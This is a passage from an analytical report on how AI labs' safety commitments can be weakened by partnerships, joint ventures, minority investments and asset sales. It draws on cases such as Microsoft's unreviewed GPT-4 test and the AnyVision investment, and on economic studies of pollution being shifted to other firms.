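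- **June 2024, after publication:** Shaw said that "after more research", Microsoft had found that Bing did run a "small flight", or limited test, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed it beforehand but had approved it later.

The first statement could be true, since a test that began with older models in 2020 might have added GPT-4 two years later. The second was false. If it was an honest mistake, Microsoft's spokesman did not know which models his company had made available to the public. The copy of the article syndicated to NZ Herald does not include the correction, so some readers will have seen only the denial.

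*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval. He also reportedly told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The test came up again in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, it was one of the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

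This is the best-documented case of a partner doing something that a shared safety rule should have prevented, because Microsoft confirmed it. But the test broke no public pledge, since the rule was an internal procedure and the White House commitments came later. There is no evidence that anyone chose India or Bing to avoid the review. Product teams at search companies run small experiments constantly, and this one may have looked routine.

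The same test might not have broken the White House pledge even if it had taken place later, because the testing duty applies to "major public releases". A company could reasonably say that a limited test is not a major release, although the people in this one were still using an untested model.

The joint board was weak because OpenAI had already given Microsoft the model. The board could refuse approval, but it relied on Microsoft to request it, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. OpenAI could have kept more control by withholding each new model until the board approved it, although Microsoft would then have had less time to build products around the model.

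### What large investors obtained

Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 was part of a wider pattern. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's investment of $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon's of $8 billion in Anthropic and Google's of $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The staff who wrote it often do not identify the companies, and they blacked out parts of the text to protect business secrets. They found that the cloud companies had obtained several kinds of rights:

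- **Technology:** More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it.
- **Outputs:** At least one cloud company could see what its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on it.
- **People:** In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams. One company called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
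- **Influence:** At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

Partnership and licence rights can give an investor much of what it would get from buying an AI lab. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". But an investor can have such rights without legally controlling the lab. Amazon and Google, for example, reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic.

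All three cloud companies also build their own models. If one of them trained a model using a lab's methods and outputs, the lab's safety framework would not cover it, because the lab did not make it. The cloud company's own framework would, but it might set a higher threshold for adding safeguards or leave out a danger that the lab tests for. Nobody has shown that a partner has released a dangerous model in this way.

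At least one agreement could affect safety more directly. It effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold itself, so the developer could not launch a new model on its own service first. A cautious developer might want a trial period on its own service, where it can watch for misuse more easily. It would have to delay its own launch until the partner was ready, or give up the trial period.

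The FTC's staff were studying competition and did not assess whether any of this made AI more dangerous. Their findings describe the agreements as they stood in September 2024, and Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated theirs. Close ties can also help safety, since engineers who work inside a partner's team can share test results and notice problems early. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a spokesperson said that regular meetings would continue and strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

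### The joint ventures of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set up a company with private equity firms, which buy businesses to improve and resell. These companies install the labs' models in other businesses, starting with those the private equity firms own. The two companies have different ownership structures, which could determine whether a lab's safety commitments cover them.

Anthropic announced its venture on 4 May. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* reports that Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were each putting in about $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million. Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026) values the venture at $1.5 billion, so Anthropic's share would be about 20%. Its engineers are to build systems based on Claude for community banks, regional hospitals and medium-sized manufacturers.

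OpenAI's venture, "The Deployment Company", raised $4 billion at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money. If the investors bought ordinary shares at that price, they would hold at most 29%. This fits a source's prediction in Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) that the company would be a majority-owned subsidiary of OpenAI. OpenAI also guaranteed the investors a gain of 17.5% if they leave after five years. This guarantee gives OpenAI a financial reason, in addition to the income from its models, to want the venture to sell as much as possible.

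A promise covering every company that OpenAI controls would probably apply to its venture. A promise by Anthropic with the same wording would probably not apply to Anthropic's venture, unless a contract lets Anthropic direct what the venture does. This difference matters more after the models are installed than during testing, because the labs still have to test their own models either way. For instance, a lab's usage policy might require a qualified person to check an AI system's medical advice, and a hospital might ask the venture's engineers to remove that step to save time.

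Anthropic can prevent this with a flow-down clause in the venture's licence. It may well have done so, but the terms are not public. Enforcement could still be difficult, because a private equity firm may own part of the venture and all of the customer. If the venture cut off the customer for breaking the rules, the firm would lose money on both. But engineers who work inside a customer's business can see how it uses the model, which is often impossible for a lab that sells through a cloud company.

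Labs can also reach the same customers without a joint venture. Constellation Research's *LLM giants just love private equity partnerships* describes an April 2026 agreement under which the private equity firm Thoma Bravo gives its companies easier access to Google Cloud's AI services, including Gemini. Those companies use Google's own platform, so Google can apply its usage policy to them directly.

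## Venture funds and minority stakes

A corporate venture fund invests its parent company's money in start-ups, usually for a minority stake. Ordinary venture funds raise money from outsiders, such as pension funds, and want a profit. A corporate parent often also wants early knowledge of a new technology, or future customers for its products. Most corporate venture stakes are far smaller than Microsoft's in OpenAI, and few come with comparable rights to a start-up's technology.

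Venture funds and minority stakes can weaken a safety promise. If a company promises to give up an activity and its fund then backs a start-up that continues it, the company may profit from the activity without breaking the promise.

### What a minority investor can do

A fund that buys a minority stake normally negotiates rights beyond its shareholder votes. The table lists the usual ones and how much each would help an investor that objected to something the start-up was doing.

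| Right | What the investor gets | Use in a dispute about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Regular accounts and budgets | Limited, since accounts rarely show what customers do with a product |
| Board seat | A director with a vote | One vote among several |
| Board observer | Someone who attends meetings without a vote | Can warn the board but not stop it |
| Veto | Power to block certain decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new classes of shares | Seldom covers the choice of products or customers |

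In the invented group described earlier, the fund V owns 20% of the start-up S. Suppose V also has one of the five seats on S's board, and an army offers S a contract for work that V's parent, P, has promised not to do. V's director can vote against the contract, but the other four directors can outvote them. Voting against it may also be hard to justify, because a director must generally act in the interests of the company on whose board they sit, and P's promise is not a good reason for S to turn down a profitable customer.

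A venture fund has more power over a start-up before it invests than after. It can ask for a clause that forbids the work, a right to audit the start-up, and a right to make the start-up buy back the shares if it breaks the clause. A start-up that badly needs money will probably agree, but one with several eager investors may take the money from someone else.

Public promises about AI rarely mention investments. Google promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons, and Microsoft's principles on facial recognition, from the same year, concern how it would "develop and deploy" the technology. This wording suits rules for engineers and sales staff, but a venture fund does not design, develop or deploy anything. A company has good reason not to guarantee the behaviour of a start-up it cannot control, but that does not explain why it would say nothing about which start-ups it finances.

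### Microsoft and AnyVision

Microsoft (2018) published six principles for its work on facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Under the last, it promised not to deploy the technology where it believed this would put people's democratic freedoms at risk.

In June 2019, Microsoft's venture fund, M12, joined a $74 million investment round in AnyVision, an Israeli start-up. The other investors included the venture firm DFJ and the investment arm of the chip maker Qualcomm. AnyVision's main product, Better Tomorrow, identifies people in live camera feeds and follows them from one camera to the next.

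*Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* (Solon, 2019) reports that, according to Microsoft, AnyVision had agreed to follow the six principles as part of M12's investment and had given Microsoft the right to audit it. The contract therefore extended the principles to a company that their published text did not mention. Microsoft would not explain how it had checked AnyVision's compliance before investing.

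#### The reports from the West Bank

AnyVision acknowledged in August 2019 that its software checked the faces of Palestinians at 27 crossings into Israel. By then, the Israeli business newspaper TheMarker had reported that the army also used a second AnyVision system, according to KrASIA's *SoftBank co-leads USD 235 million investment in facial recognition startup AnyVision*.

In October, Solon reported for NBC News that, according to five sources familiar with the matter, AnyVision's technology powered a secret military project that watched Palestinians throughout the West Bank. One source said the project was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", although Google was not involved. AnyVision won Israel's top defence prize in 2018, but the public announcement left out the company's name because the project was classified. NBC News saw a photograph of the team accepting the award.

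AnyVision's chief executive, Eylon Etshtein, first denied knowing about the project and threatened to sue. The company then apologised and said it could not speak for any country or institution. Days later, it denied taking part in any project beyond those it had already acknowledged. It also said it had reviewed every customer against Microsoft's standards and found no violations, but gave no details of the review. A former employee told Solon they had seen "no evidence that ethical considerations drove any business decisions".

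#### The audit

Microsoft used its audit rights. Biometric Update's *Former U.S. Attorney General to audit AnyVision* reported that Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, where former US attorney general Eric Holder led a team of former federal prosecutors. The team interviewed AnyVision's staff and outsiders, read documents, examined the technology and visited the company's offices in Israel.

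M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020) reported on 27 March that the available evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme and never had. Covington therefore could not substantiate a breach of Microsoft's facial recognition pledge for its portfolio companies. The auditors did confirm that AnyVision's software was in use at the checkpoints, according to iTnews' *Microsoft to divest AnyVision stake, end face recognition investing*.

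Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake* reports that legal restrictions kept sensitive information from the auditors, so "demonstrated" is a strong word for this audit. If a classified programme existed, the auditors probably weren't allowed to see the records that could prove it. But the case against AnyVision rests largely on unnamed sources, and the auditors found no support for it in months of looking. The mass surveillance is still only alleged, although the checkpoint system is documented.

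Some critics also objected to the use of face recognition at the checkpoints. Nadim Nashif, who runs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told Solon that it made the occupation more sustainable. He could hardly appeal to Microsoft's principle, because it ruled out only uses that Microsoft itself believed would endanger democratic freedoms.

#### The sale

Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway and to stop making minority investments in any company that sells facial recognition. It said the audit had reinforced how hard it is to be a minority investor in sensitive technology, because such stakes "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" that it has over its own products. It would focus instead on commercial relationships, which it said gave it more oversight and control.

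This is the one case in which a company publicly closed a gap of this kind on its own. Microsoft first used a contract, then gave up its stake when compliance proved hard to check. The new rule covered only facial recognition, not other risky uses of AI, and Microsoft said its own work on facial recognition would not change.

AnyVision survived the loss of Microsoft as an investor. It laid off half its staff in 2020, mainly because the pandemic had shrunk its clients' budgets, but Euronews (2021) cites a Reuters report that Microsoft's exit contributed. In July 2021, the company raised $235 million, more than three times the 2019 round. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, co-led the new round, and one of its directors joined AnyVision's board. AnyVision later renamed itself Oosto, and its *Ethics Update* now carries a notice that Oosto has become Metropolis.

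By selling its stake, Microsoft withdrew its money from a business it could not supervise, but it presumably also lost its right to audit that business. If later investors asked for no similar promise, AnyVision had fewer restrictions after the sale than before.

#### Does selling give more control?

Events in 2025 tested Microsoft's claim that commercial relationships give it more control. That August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain services to the Israeli military, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

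The claim is partly right. As a supplier, Microsoft could switch services off within weeks, whereas as a shareholder in AnyVision it had needed months for an audit and then had to look for a buyer. But being a supplier did not make Microsoft much more likely to discover a use it disliked. It acted on the military's use of Azure only after journalists had exposed it, much as it had with AnyVision. Microsoft would also have found it harder to stop the use if it had sold software that the customer ran on its own computers.

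### Alphabet's funds and the weapons pledge

Google's ban on AI for weapons lasted from June 2018 to February 2025. Any investment in weapons work by Alphabet's funds during those years would have been in tension with the ban, but the closest known case is ambiguous.

Google launched a fund for AI start-ups, Gradient Ventures, in July 2017. The company said in its launch post, *Introducing Gradient Ventures*, that the fund would take minority stakes and give start-ups access to experts and training as well as money. Fortune's *Google Just Joined the Latest Tech Trend* (2017) lists the fund's first four investments, which included Cogniac and Cape.

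Two years later, The Intercept (2019) reported that Cogniac supplied the US Army with software to analyse drone images quickly, and that Cape's software let police fly drones over American cities. In combat exercises, Cogniac's software had helped identify enemy combatants. Cogniac also worked for an Arizona sheriff who wanted to spot people crossing the border from Mexico. Anonymous Google employees said that such investments appeared to get around Google's commitment to vet military and police uses of AI.

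Google cannot have chosen these investments to evade its pledge, because Gradient had invested in both companies almost a year before Google made it. A trade publication had also described Cogniac's work for the army in 2017. The more relevant criticism is that Google kept the investments after making the pledge.

It is also debatable whether the pledge would have forbidden Cogniac's work, which closely resembled Project Maven, the drone footage contract that Google had let lapse. The pledge ruled out technology whose main purpose was to directly facilitate injury. A critic could say that finding combatants in drone images does directly facilitate injury. Google could answer that image analysis has many purposes, and that it had always said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

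Google answered that Gradient made small investments of $1 million to $10 million, did not take part in the start-ups' daily operations, and followed the AI Principles "when making investments". Google thereby accepted that the principles apply to a fund, but its wording describes a check at the time of purchase. Cogniac and Cape could not have had that check, because Gradient invested in them before the principles came out. Google did not say whether Gradient had reviewed its existing holdings after that.

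Google's ties to the start-ups went beyond money. Internal emails described start-ups getting access to vast amounts of Google's training data, and senior Google engineers working inside them for a time. Google's spokesperson said the start-ups got routine access to publicly available data tools, and that no Google engineer was then assigned to Cogniac. One of Cape's founders had worked at Google's research lab X and was a partner at Gradient by 2019. An investor that lends engineers helps build the product, so it has a weaker claim to be a bystander than one that only provides money.

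The second case is clearer, but it dates from August 2025, six months after Google withdrew the pledge, so there was no longer a promise about weapons for the investment to undercut. Garfinkle (2025) reports in *Blue Water Autonomy raises GV-led $50 million Series A* that GV, Alphabet's largest venture fund and formerly Google Ventures, led an investment in a maker of crewless ships intended first for the US Navy. GV's managing partner, Dave Munichiello, joined the start-up's board, according to Cushman in *Blue Water Autonomy announces USD50 million funding raise*.

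Gradient is documented to have held stakes in companies with army and police customers while Google's pledge was in force. Some Google staff allege that this circumvented the pledge. Neither case shows an Alphabet fund buying into a weapons maker during that time.

### Do the funds publish safety conditions?

GV would have had another defence if it had invested earlier. It describes itself as a firm that "invests independently from its sole limited partner, Alphabet". A limited partner provides money and leaves the management to others, so GV could say that Google's principles never applied to it, whereas Gradient, as a fund within Google, could not. GV's independence is limited, since Alphabet provides all of its money and could refuse to provide more unless GV adopted a safety policy. GV also offers to connect its start-ups with Google and other Alphabet companies.

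GV's description of itself on its website includes no safety condition for the start-ups it backs, though it could have one elsewhere or in its private agreements. Among the funds of the large AI companies, the clearest example of a condition is still the facial recognition pledge that Microsoft applied to AnyVision, which addressed surveillance rather than the dangers of frontier models. The next clearest is Gradient's statement that it follows Google's AI Principles, but the 2025 change to those principles made that commitment much weaker.

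This evidence covers only Alphabet and Microsoft. It does not show whether Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic set safety conditions for the start-ups they finance.

It can be unclear whether a venture fund associated with OpenAI or Anthropic belongs to the lab. Until 2024, Sam Altman was personally the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and its money came from outside investors such as Microsoft. Anthropic launched its Anthology Fund in 2024 with the venture firm Menlo Ventures, which provides the money. A safety commitment that applied to every company OpenAI controlled might not have covered the Startup Fund, and the same commitment by Anthropic would probably not cover the Anthology Fund, even though start-ups and the public associate both funds with the labs.

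### What an investor can promise

Companies that leave their venture funds out of their safety commitments can cite AnyVision to argue that minority investors cannot reliably monitor how a product is used. Microsoft had a written pledge, audit rights and a former attorney general investigating, and still could not be sure how an army was using the software. A fund with a smaller stake and no audit rights would know less. GV, which has about 400 active portfolio companies, could not plausibly vouch for all of their customers.

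This is a sound objection to guaranteeing what a start-up will do, but it does not apply to decisions the investor makes alone, such as whether to buy a stake. AnyVision was openly selling what it called "advanced tactical surveillance" and had a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, among its advisers. Microsoft did not need control of the company to see that this investment might conflict with its principles.

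The number of start-ups in a fund is less of an obstacle to overseeing frontier safety than to overseeing surveillance. Very few of GV's 400 companies can be training frontier models, because doing so takes enormous computing power. A fund could require only those few to publish a safety framework and let outsiders test their models. It could also detect a breach more easily than Microsoft could with AnyVision, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, whereas a customer's use of software may be a military secret.

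Selling is the weakest of the investor's options. Shares in a private start-up have no ready market, and Microsoft could not say when it would sell its stake in AnyVision or to whom. The buyer may also care less about safety than the seller did. A threat to sell probably works best on a start-up that will soon need more money, because other investors become wary when a well-known one leaves. A successful AI company with many willing investors could ignore the threat, so a fund that wants safety conditions in such a company has to get them before it invests.

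## What pollution data show about moving harm to other companies

Nobody knows whether surveillance fell when Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision, because nobody was measuring it. Pollution is easier to track. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories above a certain size report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and ground. A factory has to keep reporting when its owner changes, so researchers can test for displacement, which occurs when a harmful activity moves outside a promise's boundary without the total falling.

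Economists have used these and similar records to study subsidiaries, factories that companies sell, and production that moves to another state, country or supplier. Most of this research concerns laws and legal liability, so it is only indirect evidence about voluntary promises.

### Subsidiaries after the Bestfoods ruling

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, asked whether subsidiaries pollute more when their parents are less likely to have to pay for the clean-up. Under the US Superfund law, the EPA can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the EPA may try to recover the money from its parent. Until 1998, courts in different parts of the country disagreed about when it could. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the tests that made parents liable most easily. This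 gave parents much more protection in states where courts had used those tests, and changed little elsewhere.

The ruling created a natural experiment, because it affected some plants and not others for reasons unrelated to how much they polluted. Suppose one parent company's subsidiaries run a plant in California, where the ruling increased the parent's protection, and another in Texas, where it did not. Each plant releases 100 tonnes a year before the ruling. Afterwards, the California plant releases 103 tonnes and the Texas plant 96. Whatever reduced releases in Texas, such as a recession or a new chief executive, would probably have reduced them in California too, so a better estimate of the ruling's effect is 103 minus 96, or 7 tonnes, rather than California's rise of 3 tonnes. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison, and it is valid only if the two plants would have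 followed the same trend without the ruling.

Akey and Appel made this comparison for the plants of 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They looked mainly at releases into the ground, the focus of Superfund clean-ups. In the five years after the ruling, these releases rose by 5–9% at the affected subsidiaries relative to the others, and by about 17% where the parent was a listed company.

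Three other results support the view that the ruling caused the rise. The two groups of plants followed similar trends until the ruling. In the affected states, plants without a parent company showed no rise, so the local economy or local politics is unlikely to explain the rise among subsidiaries. That rise was also concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, whose parents were the most likely to face a bill.

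The affected plants became at least 15% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by upgrading equipment. Higher production does not seem to explain their increased pollution, since neither output nor employment changed measurably.

A parent might also have moved its use of a chemical from Texas to California, which would have left its total releases unchanged. But Akey and Appel added up each parent's releases of each chemical across all its plants and still found a rise. In a 2018 draft, they had already rejected such shifts as the main explanation. This is evidence against parents moving pollution between plants, and it suggests that they took less care at their existing plants.

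#### How large was the rise?

The 5–9% estimate is fragile. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground releases, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a plant's increase from zero to ten pounds counts more than three times as much as one from 10,000 to 20,000.

Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data with a Poisson model, which estimates the percentage change in the average number of pounds. The estimate changed from a rise of about 5% to a fall of about 5%. Given the margin of error, the true effect could have been anywhere from a fall of roughly a quarter to a rise of roughly a quarter.

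This criticism doesn't refute the original finding. Cohn and colleagues did not rerun the more convincing versions, which compare plants with the same parent. Capponi and Qu (2025) also show, in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, that a Poisson model is not always the best choice for data with many zeros. And the criticism does not apply to the result on prevention, because a yes-or-no measure needs no logarithm. So there is fairly good evidence that parents' extra protection led to less effort to prevent pollution, but only weak evidence that total pollution rose.

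A later court decision, the Apex Oil ruling of 2008, increased liability by making the creditors of some companies financially liable for damage from particular pollutants. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), companies near bankruptcy then released less of those pollutants. The liability gave creditors a new reason to press for lower emissions.

An AI company might have a similar incentive to take less care if it put a risky model in a subsidiary with little money of its own, but nobody has tested this.

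### Factories that companies sell

A company under pressure over its pollution can sell the plant that causes it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, asked whether such sales reduce pollution or only change who owns the plant. They studied 888 sales between 2000 and 2020, involving 1,105 American plants, and compared each plant's releases before and after the sale with those of plants that were not sold. In one version of the comparison, they matched each sold plant with unsold plants in the same state and industry.

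Pollution did not fall at the sold plants, either in total or relative to output, and the new owners did not do more to prevent or treat it. Duchin and colleagues also looked for reductions at the plants the sellers kept, which the sellers might have known how to clean up, and at the buyers' existing plants, but found none. The sold plants were about as likely to stay open as the others, so the companies were not simply getting rid of factories that were about to close.

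#### A worked example

Company A owns two factories, each of which releases 50 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year. A has publicly promised to halve its releases. It sells one factory to Company B, a private firm that has made no such promise, and signs a contract to keep buying everything the factory makes.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| A's reported releases | 100 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
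| B's releases | 0 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Total | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Releases from factories that supply A | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

A has kept its promise without changing anything at either factory, so its entire reported cut is displacement. If B installed better filters and reduced its factory's releases to 40 tonnes, the total would fall to 90 tonnes, and 40 of the 50 tonnes that A reported as a cut, or 80%, would be displacement.

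Whether A shows an improvement depends on which releases count as A's. The last row of the table includes its supplier's releases, so it shows no improvement. For this reason, Duchin and colleagues recommend that regulators and rating agencies count pollution from suppliers and partners. Accounting rules can also require A to recalculate its starting figure after it sells a factory, so that it has to halve the releases of the factory it kept.

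An AI company that promised to test its frontier models could similarly keep that promise by selling a model-building team to a firm that has signed no such commitment, then licensing the team's models back.

#### Who sells, and who buys

Companies were more likely to sell their dirtier plants. The average chance that a company would sell a given plant in a given year was 0.29%, but it was 0.13 percentage points higher for the most polluting quarter of plants than for the least polluting quarter. Public criticism had a larger effect, as a company was nearly twice as likely to sell a polluting plant if it had faced a publicly reported environmental incident, such as a fine, that year or the year before. Incidents did not make companies more likely to sell assets that released no toxic chemicals, which suggests that they were not selling polluting plants just to raise cash.

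The buyers faced less public pressure on average. Compared with the sellers, they were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies and 5.1 points less likely to have an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating. They were also more likely to be headquartered in a county that voted Republican, which Duchin and colleagues take as a sign of weaker local pressure over pollution.

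These differences are modest. In an interview for *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025), Xu said that buyers are "likely privately owned, often not ESG rated". Buyers did tend to be under less scrutiny than sellers, but many sales were between companies under similar scrutiny. Buyers were also less likely than sellers, on average, to default on their debts, so there is no sign that companies were passing their clean-up bills to firms about to go bankrupt.

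#### What the seller gains

The seller's ESG rating rose by about 22% of a standard deviation after a sale, and its environmental rating by 27%. If ratings followed a bell curve, this ESG increase would move a company from the middle of the ranking to ahead of about 58% of the others. The seller's chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by four to eight percentage points. Some of this fall is unsurprising, since the EPA has less reason to pursue a company over a factory it no longer owns.

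Sellers also talked more about the environment. Duchin and colleagues trained a language model to classify what managers said in their regular calls with investors. After selling a polluting plant, companies were about 12 percentage points more likely to highlight an environmental improvement. The sample average was 66%, so such claims were common even among companies that had sold nothing.

The companies that bought the factories tended to be ones that already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it, and buyers and sellers often formed new ties of this kind after the sale. In 2015, for instance, Sumitomo Rubber bought a North American tyre business from Goodyear, its joint venture partner. Duchin and colleagues call this pattern suggestive evidence of a "cosmetic redrawing of firm boundaries".

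The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, which is that a trading partner is a natural buyer because it knows the factory better than a stranger does and has more use for its products. The sellers' business ties therefore do not prove that they planned to keep the benefits of a factory while disowning its pollution. However, the pattern was specific to polluting plants. In a summary of their research, Duchin and colleagues stress that most of their findings did not hold for sales of other assets.

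#### How firm is the result?

Companies chose which factories to sell, rather than having a court ruling or lottery decide, so this design is weaker than Akey and Appel's. A factory might have been about to pollute more when its owner sold it, in which case flat pollution would be an improvement. Duchin and colleagues found that pollution stayed roughly level at both sold and unsold factories, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

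It is also hard to prove that nothing changed. The researchers calculate that their tests could have detected a change of 2–3% of a standard deviation. But the standard deviation is probably large, because a few plants release far more than the rest. The average release of a chemical was about 16,900 pounds a year, 35 times the median. A change too small for the tests to detect could therefore still be noticeable at an ordinary factory.

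An early version of the abstract reported that pollution per employee rose after a sale. The published abstract omits this claim, so it is safer to conclude that sales left pollution about the same. This result is an average, so some buyers may have cleaned up their factories.

The sales moved harmful activity outside a company's boundary while its total stayed roughly constant. They do not show that the sellers meant to mislead anyone. Xu told Moist that the sales were "perfectly legal" and that the rating agencies were doing what they could.

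### Other states, other countries and suppliers

A company can also keep its factories and change how much each one produces. For carbon dioxide, this helps the climate only if total emissions fall, because a tonne does the same damage wherever a company releases it.

#### California's carbon market

In 2013, California began to require large emitters of greenhouse gases to hold a tradable permit for each tonne, and limited the number of permits. Neighbouring states had no such rule. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real effects of climate policy*, asked whether companies responded by moving production out of California. Their data covered 2,806 industrial plants and 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015, according to Fisher College of Business' *Cap-and-trade, but at what cost?*

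Whether companies shifted their pollution depended on how easily they could raise money. Those that struggled to, typically small and medium-sized companies, shifted output and emissions to other states, where they had similar plants with spare capacity. Their total emissions rose. Companies that could raise money more easily did not shift production, but they did not reduce their total emissions either.

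Only companies that were short of money and already owned another factory moved production in response to the stricter law. A company without another factory would have had to build one, which would probably have cost more than the permits. Likewise, an AI group that already runs a second laboratory in another subsidiary could move a project much more easily than a company with only one laboratory.

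The study does not show that California's policy failed overall, because it left out power companies, which are among the largest emitters, and followed companies for only three years after the market opened.

#### Multinationals

Displacement can also be partial. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2020) compared multinationals based in countries with strict and lax environmental policies, using emissions data from CDP, an organisation that collects climate information from companies. Those based in strict countries did more of their polluting abroad, in countries with weaker rules. This was mostly because of tighter rules at home rather than the attraction of lax rules elsewhere.

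Yet the same companies emitted somewhat less carbon dioxide in total. Strict policies seem to have caused this reduction, even though some of the emissions cut at home reappeared abroad. This is like the version of the worked example in which the buyer installs better filters.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Countries with strict environmental policies often also have high wages and expensive energy, and either could drive heavy industry abroad. The figures also come from the companies. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites research by Cohen and colleagues that found "pervasive misstatement" of carbon emissions by listed American companies. If companies understate their emissions more where they face closer scrutiny, underreporting may explain some of the difference between their emissions at home and abroad.

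#### Suppliers

When a company starts buying a part it used to make, it no longer reports the emissions from producing that part as its own. *Outsourcing Climate Change* (Dai, Duan and colleagues, 2021) combined data on American companies' emissions with records of their imports. When a company imported more, its own emissions fell and those of its suppliers rose.

Some of this would happen even if no company cared about its carbon figures, because companies move production abroad to save money. In a later version of their paper, Dai and colleagues conclude that neither offshoring nor differences in regulation fully explain the pattern. They attribute much of it to managers who put their own interests ahead of their shareholders'. Importing raised short-term profits but lowered the company's value, which would suit a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results.

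Research by Dai and colleagues comes closest to the question of voluntary promises. Their article for investors points out that companies' public climate commitments cover only the emissions from their own production and energy use, so a company can make progress on its commitment by buying more from others. Their slides introduce the problem using Procter & Gamble's promise to halve its annual emissions by 2030, but this example isn't evidence that the company moved emissions to its suppliers.

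Suppliers' emissions are also much harder to measure than a factory's own. Researchers often have to estimate them from what a company buys and the average emissions of the industries that make those goods. When a company imports more, its suppliers' estimated emissions can therefore rise automatically, even if the actual suppliers are unusually clean.

### Law, liability and voluntary promises

The five studies examine different kinds of pressure, and only some of them resemble a voluntary AI commitment.

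| Study | Main pressure on the company | What happened to the harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and Appel | Less liability for parents | Subsidiaries did less to prevent it | May have risen |
| Bartram and colleagues | A law in one state | Companies short of money moved it to other states | Rose at those companies, did not fall at the others |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Laws in the home country | Companies did more of it abroad | Somewhat lower |
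| Duchin and colleagues | Public criticism and ratings | New owners took it over | About the same |
| Dai and colleagues | Several, including investors and public commitments | Suppliers took over part of it | Unclear |

Factory sales are the best comparison for AI pledges because much of the pressure on the sellers came from bad publicity and ratings. An AI company that breaks a safety pledge faces similar consequences, such as press criticism and lower scores from outside researchers. ESG ratings and the scores for the White House commitments also share a weakness, since both can improve when a company hands an activity to someone else.

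But neither study measures how much pollution companies shift to others because of a voluntary promise. Duchin and colleagues did not compare companies that had made environmental promises with companies that had not, and Dai and colleagues did not establish that a promise caused a company to import more.

Companies are probably less likely to move harm to other companies because of a voluntary promise than because of a law. Moving production is expensive, so a company will do it only to avoid something worse, and breaking a voluntary promise may have few consequences. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that investors reacted only mildly when companies missed their own carbon targets. A company in that position can miss the target or withdraw the promise, as Google did with its ban on AI for weapons, instead of selling a factory.

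On the other hand, moving AI work may be easier than moving a factory. A company can copy a model to another subsidiary's computers in hours, and engineers can change employers without a new plant being built. That would make displacement more likely, even under weak pressure. The pollution studies cannot show which of these effects is larger, and researchers would struggle to repeat them for AI because no public record follows a model from one company to the next, whereas a factory files the same annual report whoever owns it.

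## What happened when banks, investors and buyers made pledges

Many banks and investment funds have signed public pledges that resemble the AI commitments. They signed voluntarily, often chose which parts of their business to include, and faced no fine if they fell short. Researchers can check the pledges against records of loans and shareholdings, so this is better evidence than the factory studies about whether signing changes conduct. Most of the pledges changed little, but some of the more precise ones changed what banks financed, and their effect depended heavily on what they included and excluded.

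### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

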